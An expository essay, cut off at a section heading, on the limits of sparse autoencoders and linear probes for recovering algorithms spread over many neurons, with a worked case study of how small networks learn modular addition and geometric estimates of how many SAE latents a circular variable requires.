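# Limits of sparse autoencoders and linear probes for recovering algorithms distributed across many directions

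## Sparse autoencoders, linear probes and what it means to recover an algorithm

Sparse autoencoders and linear probes are two tools for reading the internal state of a neural network. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that examines the internals of trained networks to find out how they turn inputs into outputs. A network's procedure comes from training on examples rather than being written by a person, and researchers can inspect only the numbers inside the trained network. At each layer and each position in the input, the network holds a list of numbers called its activation vector.

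Both tools describe activation vectors using directions. A direction is a fixed vector of length one in the same space, and the amount of an activation vector along it is their dot product, a single number. To train a linear probe, a researcher picks a variable in advance, such as whether the text is in French, and fits the direction that best predicts it. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, doesn't need a variable chosen in advance. It learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each activation vector by adding up a few of them. Difficulty arises when the variables or steps of a learned procedure are spread over many directions or neurons. Judging how serious this is requires a fairly precise account of what the tools do and what would count as "recovering" a procedure.

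### Features, directions and superposition

A feature, here, is any property or variable that the network itself represents, whatever shape the representation takes. The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about that shape: the network represents each feature as an amount along one direction, and combines features by addition. In symbols,

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where x is the activation vector, each w is the direction of one feature, and each f is the amount of that feature in the current input. The idea owes something to a 2013 finding about word vectors, that "king" minus "queen" comes out close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed vector carried the change of gender. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) made the hypothesis popular. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and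 447 in 2025.

The linear representation hypothesis has a strong and a weak version. The strong version applies to every feature a network uses, so a single feature that doesn't lie along a line refutes it, and researchers have found several. The weak version applies only to some features. Lee and colleagues object that nobody can refute the weak version, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the features it covers. They would prefer each claim to specify one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, instead divide the hypothesis into the claim that every feature lies along a line and the claim that an activation vector is a sparse sum of features, meaning a sum in which most terms are zero. They dispute only the first. Recent statements of the hypothesis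 include sparsity explicitly. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), for example, requires the amount of each feature to be non-negative, with at most K features above zero on any input.

Sparsity matters because networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions. This is called superposition, and it works by letting the features' directions overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. Red, green and blue can be given the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. Each colour can then be read back by taking the dot product with its direction and replacing any negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU.

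| Amounts of red, green, blue | Activation vector | Dot products | Reading after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 2, 2, 0 | (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 2, 2, 2 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one colour is present, its amount is recovered exactly. When two are present, they interfere, and each reads at half its true amount. Three equal colours cancel, and no decoder could distinguish them from no colour at all, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note of this arrangement in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The scheme is useful when features rarely occur together.

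The width a network needs depends on how its features are recovered. If up to k features are active at once, a single linear map that recovers every combination needs a width that grows nearly as k², while a procedure that searches for a sparse solution can work with a width that grows as k, up to a logarithmic factor. Shi and colleagues also warn against the common shortcut of inferring superposition from neurons that respond to several features. A feature can involve every neuron in a layer and still be one direction, so neurons can respond to several features even when the features' directions are perpendicular and do not overlap. For example, rotating two perpendicular directions by 45° can make every neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost.

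### The sparse autoencoder

If activation vectors really are sparse sums of directions, then finding the directions is an inverse problem: given many sums, recover the terms. An SAE is a small network that researchers train to do this. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form, which has an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

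x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer list z, most of whose entries should be zero. Each entry belongs to one latent, a unit of the SAE. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's own direction, a column of the matrix D, and adds the results to produce the reconstruction x̂. The full set of columns is the dictionary, and b and c are constant offsets. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make this loss small over many activation vectors:

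loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latent values multiplied by λ, a penalty weight that the researcher sets. This penalty discourages the use of latents, but it also shrinks all the values towards zero, including those of latents that should be active. The TopK variant avoids this shrinkage by dropping the penalty. It keeps the k largest entries of z, sets the others to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. This method goes back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) and lets a researcher choose the number of active latents directly.

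Gao and colleagues trained a TopK dictionary of 16 million latents on activation vectors from GPT-4. When they replaced those vectors with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4's performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. So even a very large dictionary leaves out a good deal that the model uses. Part of the loss may come from the encoder. An SAE's encoder picks directions in a single pass, whereas a sparse-coding algorithm would search for the best few for each vector. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the encoder's result can fall short of the best sparse code.

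The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary, which is not a count of anything in the network. Careful writers therefore call the dictionary's units "latents" and keep "feature" for what the network represents. Researchers disagree about whether the latents match the features.

### Transcoders and linear probes

An SAE describes a state. A transcoder describes a step. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, attention sublayers move information between positions, and between them sit MLP sublayers, which pass the vector at each position through a bank of neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, kept the encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty of the SAE but changed the target. The transcoder receives the MLP's input and has to predict the MLP's output:

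loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction. Transcoders are meant to make it easier to trace how one latent affects another through an MLP. An SAE latent typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing its effect means tracking all of them, and the result changes with every input. When transcoders replace the MLPs, the direct effect of an earlier latent on a later one is the earlier latent's value, which depends on the input, multiplied by a dot product between two fixed directions.

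However, that convenience carries over to the network only as far as the transcoder approximates the MLP, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody has bounded the effect of the approximation error on these calculated connections. Findings on the quality of the approximation are also mixed. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least as good as SAEs on three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, while Gemma Scope, the paper introducing a large public collection of SAEs, reports that transcoders were worse than SAEs in six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

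The linear probe is much the simplest of the three tools. Its equation is

ŷ = Wx + b

with ŷ the prediction of the chosen variable. The researcher runs the network on labelled examples, records the activation vectors, and adjusts W and b until the predictions fit the labels. The network's own weights stay frozen throughout. For a quantity, such as a date, ŷ is the estimate itself. For a choice among several classes, W has one row per class and the largest entry of ŷ wins.

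A poor score from a linear probe does not show that the variable is missing. In a small example from Shi and colleagues, a single number stores two rare yes-or-no features as their difference, x = f₁ − f₂. Applying ReLU to x and to −x recovers both features, except on the few inputs where both are present. But the best linear probe explains only half the variance of either feature, however rare they are.

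### Three standards of recovery

An algorithm here consists of variables, operations on them, and an order in which the operations run. In the rule for leap years, for example, the variables are whether a year is divisible by 4, by 100, and by 400. The rule sets the answer to yes if the year is divisible by 4, then to no if it is divisible by 100, then back to yes if it is divisible by 400. Running these steps in reverse order would wrongly make 1900 a leap year.

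Suppose a network is trained on the years 1901 to 2099 and correctly identifies every leap year among them. It may have learned the full rule, but it may also have learned "every fourth year", which is correct throughout that range, or memorized a list of the 49 leap years in it. Its answers for those years would be the same in all three cases. The every-fourth-year shortcut would wrongly count 2100 as a leap year, and the list would miss 2104.

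The least demanding standard for recovering a network's algorithm is that one can decode a variable from the activation vector. If a probe accurately predicts "divisible by 4" on fresh examples, the network meets this standard. This is evidence that the information is present, but it can be present for uninteresting reasons, since even networks with random weights make many functions of their input linearly decodable. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish the claim that a feature is linearly decodable from the claim that the rest of the network uses it.

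Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing part of its internal state and checking whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. In the leap-year network, they would alter only the part of the activation vector that supposedly carries "divisible by 4" and see whether the answer flips. Information can be decodable from a part of a network that has little effect on the output. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Wes Gurnee and others on single neurons that detect French text. Removing one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

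A second standard is that the description of the internal state should be short, because accurate reconstruction alone can leave its structure unexplained. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues give the limiting case of an infinitely wide SAE that uses one latent at a time. It could reconstruct everything perfectly by placing a latent wherever an activation vector might fall, but we would learn nothing about structure from it. In the leap-year network, 49 latents with one year each would be a milder case of the same problem.

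Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* turns this into a general objection. It argues that understanding an activation space means being able to explain it in concepts one understands, well enough that someone else could build a working equivalent. A list of features with plain-language descriptions could be enough only if the exact placement of the feature directions were arbitrary. But the directions for the days of the week lie around a circle in the right order, so placement carries information. Including the decoder matrix would supply that information, but as a huge table of numbers that is no more of an explanation than the network's weights.

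The dictionary may still be useful. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue in effect that an SAE with low reconstruction error must have preserved the geometry somewhere in its latents, but may not have organised it in a usable way. That seems right, so it matters how many latents one has to read together. That number depends partly on how the SAE was trained. In one case that Shi and colleagues report, an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a cluster around a single high-variance direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output and later activation vectors used two. Intervening on that direction after the first token hardly changed the model's behaviour.

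The most demanding standard, called mechanistic faithfulness, is that the explanation reproduces the steps the network takes. It should name the variables the network computes, the operations that connect them and the order of those operations. It should also correctly predict the network's behavior on unfamiliar inputs and under interventions that were not used to construct the explanation. The explanation has to match the network even where the network is wrong. If the network has learned that every fourth year is a leap year, a faithful explanation predicts that it will misclassify 2100.

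None of these standards guarantees the next. Shi and colleagues make the same point about their finer, six-level scale. "Every fourth year" is shorter than the real rule but misdescribes any network that learned the real rule. A surrogate can also preserve a network's output while computing it in a different way.

### Four things that "distributed" can mean

People call an algorithm distributed for at least four reasons, and the reasons have little in common.

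The mildest case is superposition. In the example above, red, green and blue share two dimensions, and green and blue each involve both neurons, but every colour still has one direction. SAEs are best suited to this case. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gives a theorem that when a sparse system of directions exists and the space it describes is rich enough, the system is rigid, which is some reason to hope that there is a definite dictionary to find.

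A single variable can also occupy several dimensions. For example, the days of the week lie on a circle, which needs two coordinates. Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that are never active together, as with breeds of dog. A circle can't be split in either way, so it counts as genuinely multi-dimensional. Bhalla and colleagues model activation vectors as sums of points on manifolds, which can be curved. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray. An SAE can only use straight rays, so it may represent a curve with many latents, each covering part of it. It is not settled whether these circles are single multi-dimensional features, because a circle can also arise when a layer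 compresses several correlated one-dimensional features.

The third meaning concerns operations. In small networks that learn modular addition, many neurons each contribute a small part of one calculation, and none performs a whole step. The variables before and after a step may be easy to describe even though the step itself is not. Shi and colleagues report that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a network of fixed depth that can compute every task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers.

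Finally, a network may add up the outputs of many partial rules instead of using one compact rule. In a network that identifies leap years, for example, one unit could lower the score for odd years, one could raise it for years with an even tens digit that end in 0, 4 or 8, one could raise it for years with an odd tens digit that end in 2 or 6, and one could sharply lower it for years ending in 00. Each unit alone is wrong or inactive for many of the years from 1901 to 2099, but their total is right for all of them except 2000, which would need another rule. A long list of units would accurately describe this network, but a dictionary can also produce a long list from a compact computation, and the two lists may look alike.

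For each of these cases, we need to know whether it forces a direction-based method to use many units, either latents or probe directions, and if so, which standard of recovery fails. A circle that takes fifty latents may still be easy to decode, but its description is no longer short. With a shared operation, the worry is nearly the reverse, that every variable decodes cleanly from a few directions while the steps stay hidden. If a network really does compute by voting, fifty units might be the right answer.

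## An algorithm spread over many neurons: addition modulo a prime

Addition modulo a prime is the best-studied case of an operation that a network divides among many neurons. The task is to add two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and keep the remainder after dividing by a prime p. With p = 59, 40 + 30 gives 11. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so its input doesn't show that 40 comes right after 39. It gives every possible answer c a score, called a logit, and predicts the answer with the highest logit.

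Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained a two-layer network to add modulo 97, using a fifth of all pairs. The network got its training pairs right within 2,000 steps but needed more than 30,000 to reach 99% accuracy on the rest, a delay called grokking. Memorized sums don't help with unseen pairs, so a network that has grokked must contain a more general procedure.

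### Adding angles on several circles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one small transformer adds numbers modulo a prime p. The network adds much as we add hours on a clock, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. If the p numbers sit at equal intervals around a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles, and full turns don't change the result. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, on which the numbers would lie along a single direction.

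The network first gives each number a point on a circle, so that a becomes (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency. It sets how far round the circle each number lies from the one before. The network then combines the two points using the trigonometric identities for sums of angles:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

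Finally, it scores each candidate c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

This score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others. It is a dot product with two fixed numbers, cos(wc) and sin(wc), so a linear layer can calculate it.

The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be small. At p = 59, the right answer would score 1 and the runner-up 0.994. Using several frequencies widens the margin because a candidate that is close to the right answer on one circle is usually far from it on another. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that one of their networks used the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. If these four count equally, the right answer scores 4 and no other candidate scores more than 1.9.

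These variables suit linear methods fairly well because each circle takes up only two dimensions. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time, on addition modulo 113. The network had a 256-dimensional state but used only six frequencies, and 12 dimensions of its output weights were enough for perfect accuracy. For each frequency w, two directions in the final state carried cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) with errors under 2%.

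Rangamani also removed frequencies from the output weights. Removing any one frequency left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Removing three reduced it to 87%, removing four to 28%, and removing all six to chance. Someone who removed only one frequency could have wrongly concluded that the network didn't use it.

The middle step is harder to explain because the identities multiply quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b, and a linear layer can only add them.

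### The pizza variant

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. In the first, an ordinary transformer, attention can do the multiplication, and the network used the procedure above, which they call the clock. In the second, they held the attention weights constant, so the MLP received only the average of the two points. This network learned a different procedure, which they call the pizza.

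The average of two points on a circle lies halfway between them, inside the circle:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by identifying which thin slice of the pizza contains the midpoint. The angle of that line is w(a+b)/2, half the angle used in the final scoring step. The factor in front may also be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre. Doubling the angle gives the required w(a+b) and removes the effect of the sign, because the extra half turn becomes a full turn.

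Doubling an angle doesn't require multiplying the inputs. Zhong and colleagues point out that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and a pair of ReLU neurons can produce an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The pizza's score for a candidate is then

score(c) = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The first factor is a weakness when a and b lie nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and the right answer barely stands out. Using several circles helps, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on another. The pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles.

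That factor is also the best way to tell the two algorithms apart. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the pizza network's logits and the clock formula explained 75%. The 75% means little, because *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that each algorithm's formulas explain 81% of the variance in synthetic data made from the other. A better test is whether the right answer's logit changes with a − b. Zhong and colleagues measured how much that logit varies among pairs with the same difference, relative to its variation over all pairs. The ratio was 0.85 for their clock network and 0.17 for their pizza network.

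Whether a network learns the clock or the pizza algorithm depends on details of its architecture. When Zhong and colleagues gradually blended constant attention into ordinary attention, networks switched sharply from clock to pizza, and wider networks switched sooner. Some networks may contain both algorithms, but many contain neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in the study, and at most 12% of those with two to four layers, had clean circular embeddings. In the others, the numbers lay on lines or more tangled curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. The account that follows therefore applies to many small networks, but not to every network that can add.

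### Each neuron as one rectangle

Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every input and established that it doubles angles. Yip and colleagues explained how the neurons do this together. In their main pizza network, which has 512 neurons, nearly every neuron responds mostly to one frequency w, and an angle φ describes its role. Leaving aside a factor that depends on a − b, the neuron's activation is proportional to ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)), and it adds to the logit of c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). The output angle is almost exactly twice the input angle φ.

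If the neurons' angles go all the way round the circle, adding up their contributions approximates an integral. For the cosine part, the integral over a full turn is

∫ |cos(s/2 + φ)| cos(2φ) dφ = (4/3) cos s

The absolute value appears because two neurons with opposite angles have the same output weights, and their ReLUs add up to |x|. The right-hand side follows from expanding |cos θ| into cosines: 2/π + (4/π)(cos(2θ)/3 − cos(4θ)/15 + cos(6θ)/35 − …). Setting θ = s/2 + φ turns the first cosine into cos(s + 2φ). When we multiply the series by cos(2φ) and integrate over a full turn of φ, every other term integrates to zero, leaving (4/3) cos s. Using −sin(2φ) instead gives (4/3) sin s, so inputs that depend on s/2 produce outputs that depend on s.

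A real network has finitely many neurons, so each neuron supplies one rectangle in an estimate of the area under the curve, with a width set by the strength of the neuron's weights. Even eight equally strong neurons, with φ at intervals of 45°, give a fairly good estimate. The table uses s = 60° and groups the neurons into opposite pairs.

| Angles φ of the pair | Combined activation | Candidate angle it favours most |
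|---|---|---|
| 0° and 180° | 0.87 | 0° |
| 45° and 225° | 0.26 | 270° |
| 90° and 270° | 0.50 | 180° |
| 135° and 315° | 0.97 | 90° |

The pairs that favour 0° and 180° partly cancel, leaving 0.37 towards 0°. The other two pairs leave 0.71 towards 90°. Together, these two results point to 63°, close to the correct 60°.

For any s, the eight rectangles for the cosine part add up to

(4/3) cos s + (4/35) cos 3s + (4/99) cos 5s + …

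The largest error term is 3/35 of the wanted term, or about 9%. The error terms sometimes add up, so the total error can be larger, and at s = 0 the estimate is 18% too high. The sum simplifies to (π/2)(|cos(s/2)| − |sin(s/2)|), a constant multiple of the approximation that Zhong and colleagues gave. Sixteen evenly spaced neurons would reduce the largest error term to 1.5% of the wanted term.

Yip and colleagues measured errors of 3% to 5% for the four frequencies of their main network. Evenly spaced neurons would give smaller errors, since frequency 12 alone has over a hundred neurons. But the neurons' angles are spaced almost as unevenly as if they had been drawn at random.

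No single neuron carries out a step of the algorithm. A neuron with φ = 0 raises the logits of candidates near 0° and lowers those near 180° on every input that activates it, and a and b change only how strongly it does this. The total over the pairs in the table favours 60°, although no single pair does. One could correctly describe all 512 neurons by the inputs that activate them and the answers they promote without ever mentioning addition. The short formula appears only after one sorts the neurons by frequency and angle.

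The formula also isn't quite complete. The main network's logits fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula (R² of 0.98 against 0.86), even though the network has constant attention. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker second frequency in each neuron, usually twice the main one. This second frequency supports the right answer when a and b are nearly opposite, where the pizza algorithm is weakest. Zhong and colleagues had noticed such extra circles but thought they mattered little to the final predictions.

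Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with different random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. The integration error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies in those 100 networks. They also used the integral to prove bounds on the MLP's error without running every input. I think this is good evidence for the integration mechanism in this architecture, though a substantial minority of networks fit it less well.

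### How neurons share out frequencies and angles

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reports that first-layer neurons are close to a cosine in *a* plus a cosine in *b* in transformers with ordinary attention, constant attention or no attention. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how such neurons combine, using a two-layer network with 512 neurons trained on addition modulo 23. After training, each neuron had a single frequency, and all 11 possible frequencies occurred. Neurons with the same frequency had similar strengths, and their angles were spread roughly evenly around the circle.

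To make the algebra manageable, He and colleagues replace ReLU with squaring. One neuron's contribution to the logit of c is then proportional to

cos²(w(a−b)/2) · [cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c) + 4φ)]

Only the first term in the brackets identifies the right answer. The second can be twice as large and doesn't depend on the sum. Both unwanted terms contain φ and the first doesn't, so adding up neurons with evenly spread angles cancels the unwanted terms while the first accumulates.

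He and colleagues call this majority voting, but it differs from the leap-year example, where the network adds up many separate rules and a faithful description has to list them. In the modular addition network, one formula generates every neuron's weights from its frequency and angle.

They also replaced the ReLUs of a trained network with other functions, without retraining it. With the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, the network still got every pair right. With x or x³, accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance for 23 answers. The function needs an even part, meaning a part that takes the same value at x and −x. The algorithm still worked with the first three functions even though they greatly changed the outputs of individual neurons, which is strong evidence that the algorithm lies in the arrangement of the weights across neurons.

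The theory also predicts that if all frequencies contribute equally, the logits have a tall peak at a + b and two false peaks, half as tall, at 2a and 2b. For 40 + 30 modulo 59, the false peaks are at 21 and 1. They come from the pizza algorithm's remaining dependence on a − b, and they don't change the answer as long as the true peak is tall enough.

Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained ReLU networks with 256 neurons on addition modulo 97, giving each neuron separate input weights for a and b. These weights were close to square waves, which jump between two values, rather than cosines. The frequencies still matched, and each neuron's output angle was the sum of its two input angles. When the input angles are equal, this is the doubling rule.

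Swaroop also built networks directly from this recipe, with random angles, to see how many neurons the recipe needs. Accuracy was 7% with 16 neurons, 44% with 64, 80% with 128 and 98% with 256. A single neuron's contribution to the right answer's logit is mostly noise, with an average only about 0.3 times its standard deviation.

In another experiment, Swaroop gave networks wrong labels for 30% of their training pairs, and the networks reached only 0.4% accuracy on unseen pairs. Replacing their weights with ideal waves of the same frequencies and angles raised accuracy to 95.8%. The original networks evidently contained much of the algorithm, even though they couldn't add unseen pairs correctly. But the idealized version is not a mechanistically faithful explanation of the originals, because it correctly answers nearly all the unseen pairs they get wrong.

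It is less clear why training produces waves at all. According to He and colleagues, frequencies compete within each neuron, and the one that happens to start out strongest and best aligned between the input and output weights wins. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that splitting the weights into waves at the start of an analysis already assumes that waves are relevant, and tries to derive the waves from the training data instead.

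### Nonlinear functions of a spread-out feature

A nonlinearity acts on one neuron at a time, so it may seem unable to affect much a feature spread thinly over a hundred neurons. Hoagy Cunningham, who worked on one of the first SAE papers, was troubled by this and later came up with a reply.

The nonlinearity is GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is nearly straight close to zero. If a feature sits on a single neuron, GELU turns values of 1 and −1 into 0.84 and −0.16, a strongly nonlinear response. If we spread the same feature over 100 neurons, along a direction with an entry of 0.1 for each, every neuron receives only 0.1 or −0.1. Reading the result back along that direction gives 0.54 or −0.46, an almost linear response.

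Cunningham replies that the network can scale up the feature. Multiplying it by 10, the square root of 100, gives each neuron an input of 1 or −1 again, and the total response has the same shape as the single neuron's but is ten times as large. He had assumed that the network would need a factor of 100, which would be much harder to accommodate. But the larger inputs interfere more with other features, so fewer features can be active at once.

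ReLU doesn't need this rescaling, since its bend is at zero whatever the scale, but the signs of the direction's entries still matter. If half are 0.1 and half are −0.1, reading back along the same direction returns exactly half the input, whether the input is positive or negative, so the output is linear in the input. Cunningham inferred that useful directions should have entries of mostly one sign.

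The pizza network gets around that conclusion. Its input pattern across the neurons is a wave in φ, with as many negative entries as positive ones. Reading back along the same wave would recover only the half angle that went in. The network instead reads along a wave with twice the frequency in φ, which recovers the whole angle.

### What could a sparse autoencoder find here?

Apollo Research's essay on SAE feature geometry proposes testing SAEs on internal structures that are already understood. Jason Gross, who co-wrote the integration account, replied with the pizza network as an example and asked what an SAE could find in its neurons, even in theory. The frequencies, the order of the neurons and a couple of overall scales determine almost everything about the geometry of the neurons' activations, apart from some unevenness in the spacing. It isn't obvious how a list of directions could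 express that.

The neurons themselves form a dictionary, but it isn't sparse, since about half the neurons in each frequency group are active on any input. A sparse dictionary exists if we idealise slightly by assuming that each neuron carries exactly one frequency. With p = 59, the midpoint of a and b can lie in 118 directions from the centre of each circle, two for every possible sum. Each direction produces its own activation pattern across the neurons, and the midpoint's distance from the centre only scales that pattern. With one latent per pattern, the four frequencies of the network that Yip and colleagues studied would need 472 latents. Exactly four would be active on any input, and they would reconstruct the activations perfectly.

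This dictionary would be a lookup table of sums, nearly as long as the list of 512 neurons it replaces. It would still score very well on the usual measures, because it would be sparse and accurate, and each latent would have a clear meaning, such as "the sum is 11, and the midpoint is on this side of the centre". But those meanings would not include the order of the angles or the doubling rule, which someone would have to recover from the geometry of the latents' directions.

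No published study seems to have trained an SAE on a modular-addition network and counted the latents it needs, so it is an open question whether training would produce this table, the neurons themselves or a mixture of the two.

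## Why a sparse dictionary spends many latents on one variable

An SAE's loss can favour using many latents even for a single circle. Suppose a variable such as the time of day puts the activation vector at (cos θ, sin θ), a point on the unit circle. Four latents can reconstruct every point on this circle exactly. If only one latent may be active at a time, representing the circle can take dozens or hundreds.

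The counts below are derived from geometry, not measured on trained SAEs. Unless stated otherwise, the assumptions are that every angle is equally likely, the activation vector contains only the circle, and the encoder finds the best latent values for each point. Real encoders can't always find those values, and the difference matters.

### Covering a circle

A latent's value can't be negative, so each axis needs two latents, one for each end. Their directions are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their values are

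ReLU(cos θ), ReLU(−cos θ), ReLU(sin θ), ReLU(−sin θ)

At θ = 150°, for example, the point is (−0.87, 0.5). The latent for (−1, 0) has the value 0.87, the latent for (0, 1) has the value 0.5, and the other two are zero. This axis code reconstructs the point exactly at every angle and never uses more than two latents at once.

Now suppose that only one latent may be active. If N latents point in evenly spaced directions, each has to cover an arc of 360°/N. For a point at an angle δ from the latent's direction, the best value is cos δ, which leaves a squared error of sin²δ. The average over the arc is

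mean squared error = 1/2 − (N/4π) sin(2π/N) ≈ π²/(3N²)

An error of 1% of the squared radius therefore takes about 18 latents, 0.1% takes about 57, and 0.01% takes about 181.

Adjusting the latent's value hardly helps here, because all points on the circle are the same distance from the origin. Rosenblatt and Roychowdhury (2018) prove in *Uniform distributions on curves and quantization* that when each arc is represented by one fixed point, equal arcs are best and the error is exactly 1 − (N²/π²) sin²(π/N), which is also close to π²/(3N²).

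These counts are for a variable that can take any value on the circle. The day of the week has only seven values, so seven latents with one active at a time could reconstruct it perfectly, and each latent would have an obvious name. Tiling takes many latents when a variable has many values.

Bhalla and colleagues name the possibilities. In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents reconstructs every point of the manifold, as the axis code does. In tiling, different latents cover different regions. They call this shattering if the sets of active latents in different regions barely overlap, as with one latent per arc, and dilution if the sets overlap a lot but no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

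They also give a theorem on when compact capture is possible. Suppose the manifold spans k dimensions, k latents span exactly the same space, and the dot product of any two directions in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value. If the reconstruction error is also low, an ideal sparse-coding procedure will capture the manifold compactly. For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3. With 18 tiles, neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.94, so the theorem doesn't apply to a dictionary that already contains tiles. Taken literally, it doesn't apply to the axis code either, since opposite directions have a dot product of −1. The theorem shows that a suitable dictionary would allow compact capture, but not that training will find one.

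The position of the tiles is also arbitrary. Rotating all N directions by the same angle leaves the error unchanged, so two training runs can divide the circle differently and do equally well. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this as one reason why SAEs trained on the same data often have different latents. They also suggest why steering a model with one latent often works badly. Raising the value of a single tile moves the point outwards, off the circle, rather than around it.

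### Surfaces and pairs of variables

Tiling gets more expensive as the number of dimensions grows. Aydin (2025), in *Asymptotics of the quantization problem on metric measure spaces*, proves a general result about replacing a d-dimensional surface with N fixed points. Under mild conditions, the typical distance from the surface to the nearest point falls as N^(−1/d), even if the points may lie off the surface. The squared error therefore falls as N^(−2/d), and the number of points needed grows as

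N ∝ (squared error)^(−d/2)

Reducing the error tenfold multiplies the number of latents needed by about 3.2 for a curve, by 10 for a two-dimensional surface and by 1,000 for a six-dimensional one. These figures assume that each latent reconstructs only one point. A latent with an adjustable value covers a whole ray, so variation in the vectors' length doesn't count towards d. The axis code needs only two latents for each dimension that the surface spans, whatever the error.

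A network that adds two numbers has to hold two circular variables at once. Together they form a torus, with points (cos a, sin a, cos b, sin b). An SAE can tile each circle separately, with latents such as "a is near 40°", or tile the whole torus, with latents such as "a is near 40° and b is near 200°". The table compares both tilings with the axis code, assuming a and b are independent and always both present. Errors are fractions of a point's squared length, which is 2.

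| Code | Latents for 1% error | Latents for 0.1% error | Active at once | Mean sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axis code | 8 | 8 | up to 4 | 2.55 |
| Separate tiles for each circle | 36 | 115 | 2 | about 2 |
| Tiles for the whole torus | 329 | 3,290 | 1 | about 1.41 |

The whole-torus counts are for a square grid, and hexagonal patches would reduce them by about 4%. The code with the most latents has the fewest active at once and the lowest sum of values, so it scores best on both of the usual measures of sparsity. It is also the hardest to interpret, because every latent mixes two variables that the network may process separately.

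Allowing a few more latents to be active at once greatly reduces the dictionary size needed. *On the Minimal Overcompleteness Allowing Universal Sparse Representation* (Mulayoff and Michaeli, 2018) bounds the dictionary size needed to approximate every vector in D dimensions with at most k active latents. The ratio of latents to dimensions grows roughly as (1/r)^(D/k − 1), where r is the distance between a vector and its approximation, as a fraction of the vector's length. With eight dimensions and r = 0.1, which is a squared error of 1%, the ratio is on the order of ten million for one active latent and a thousand for two. With eight active latents, a dictionary of the eight axes represents every vector exactly. The bounds assume an ideal encoder and latent values of either sign. They also cover every direction in the space, so approximating only the vectors on a thin surface inside it would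 take fewer latents.

### How sparsity rewards the longer code
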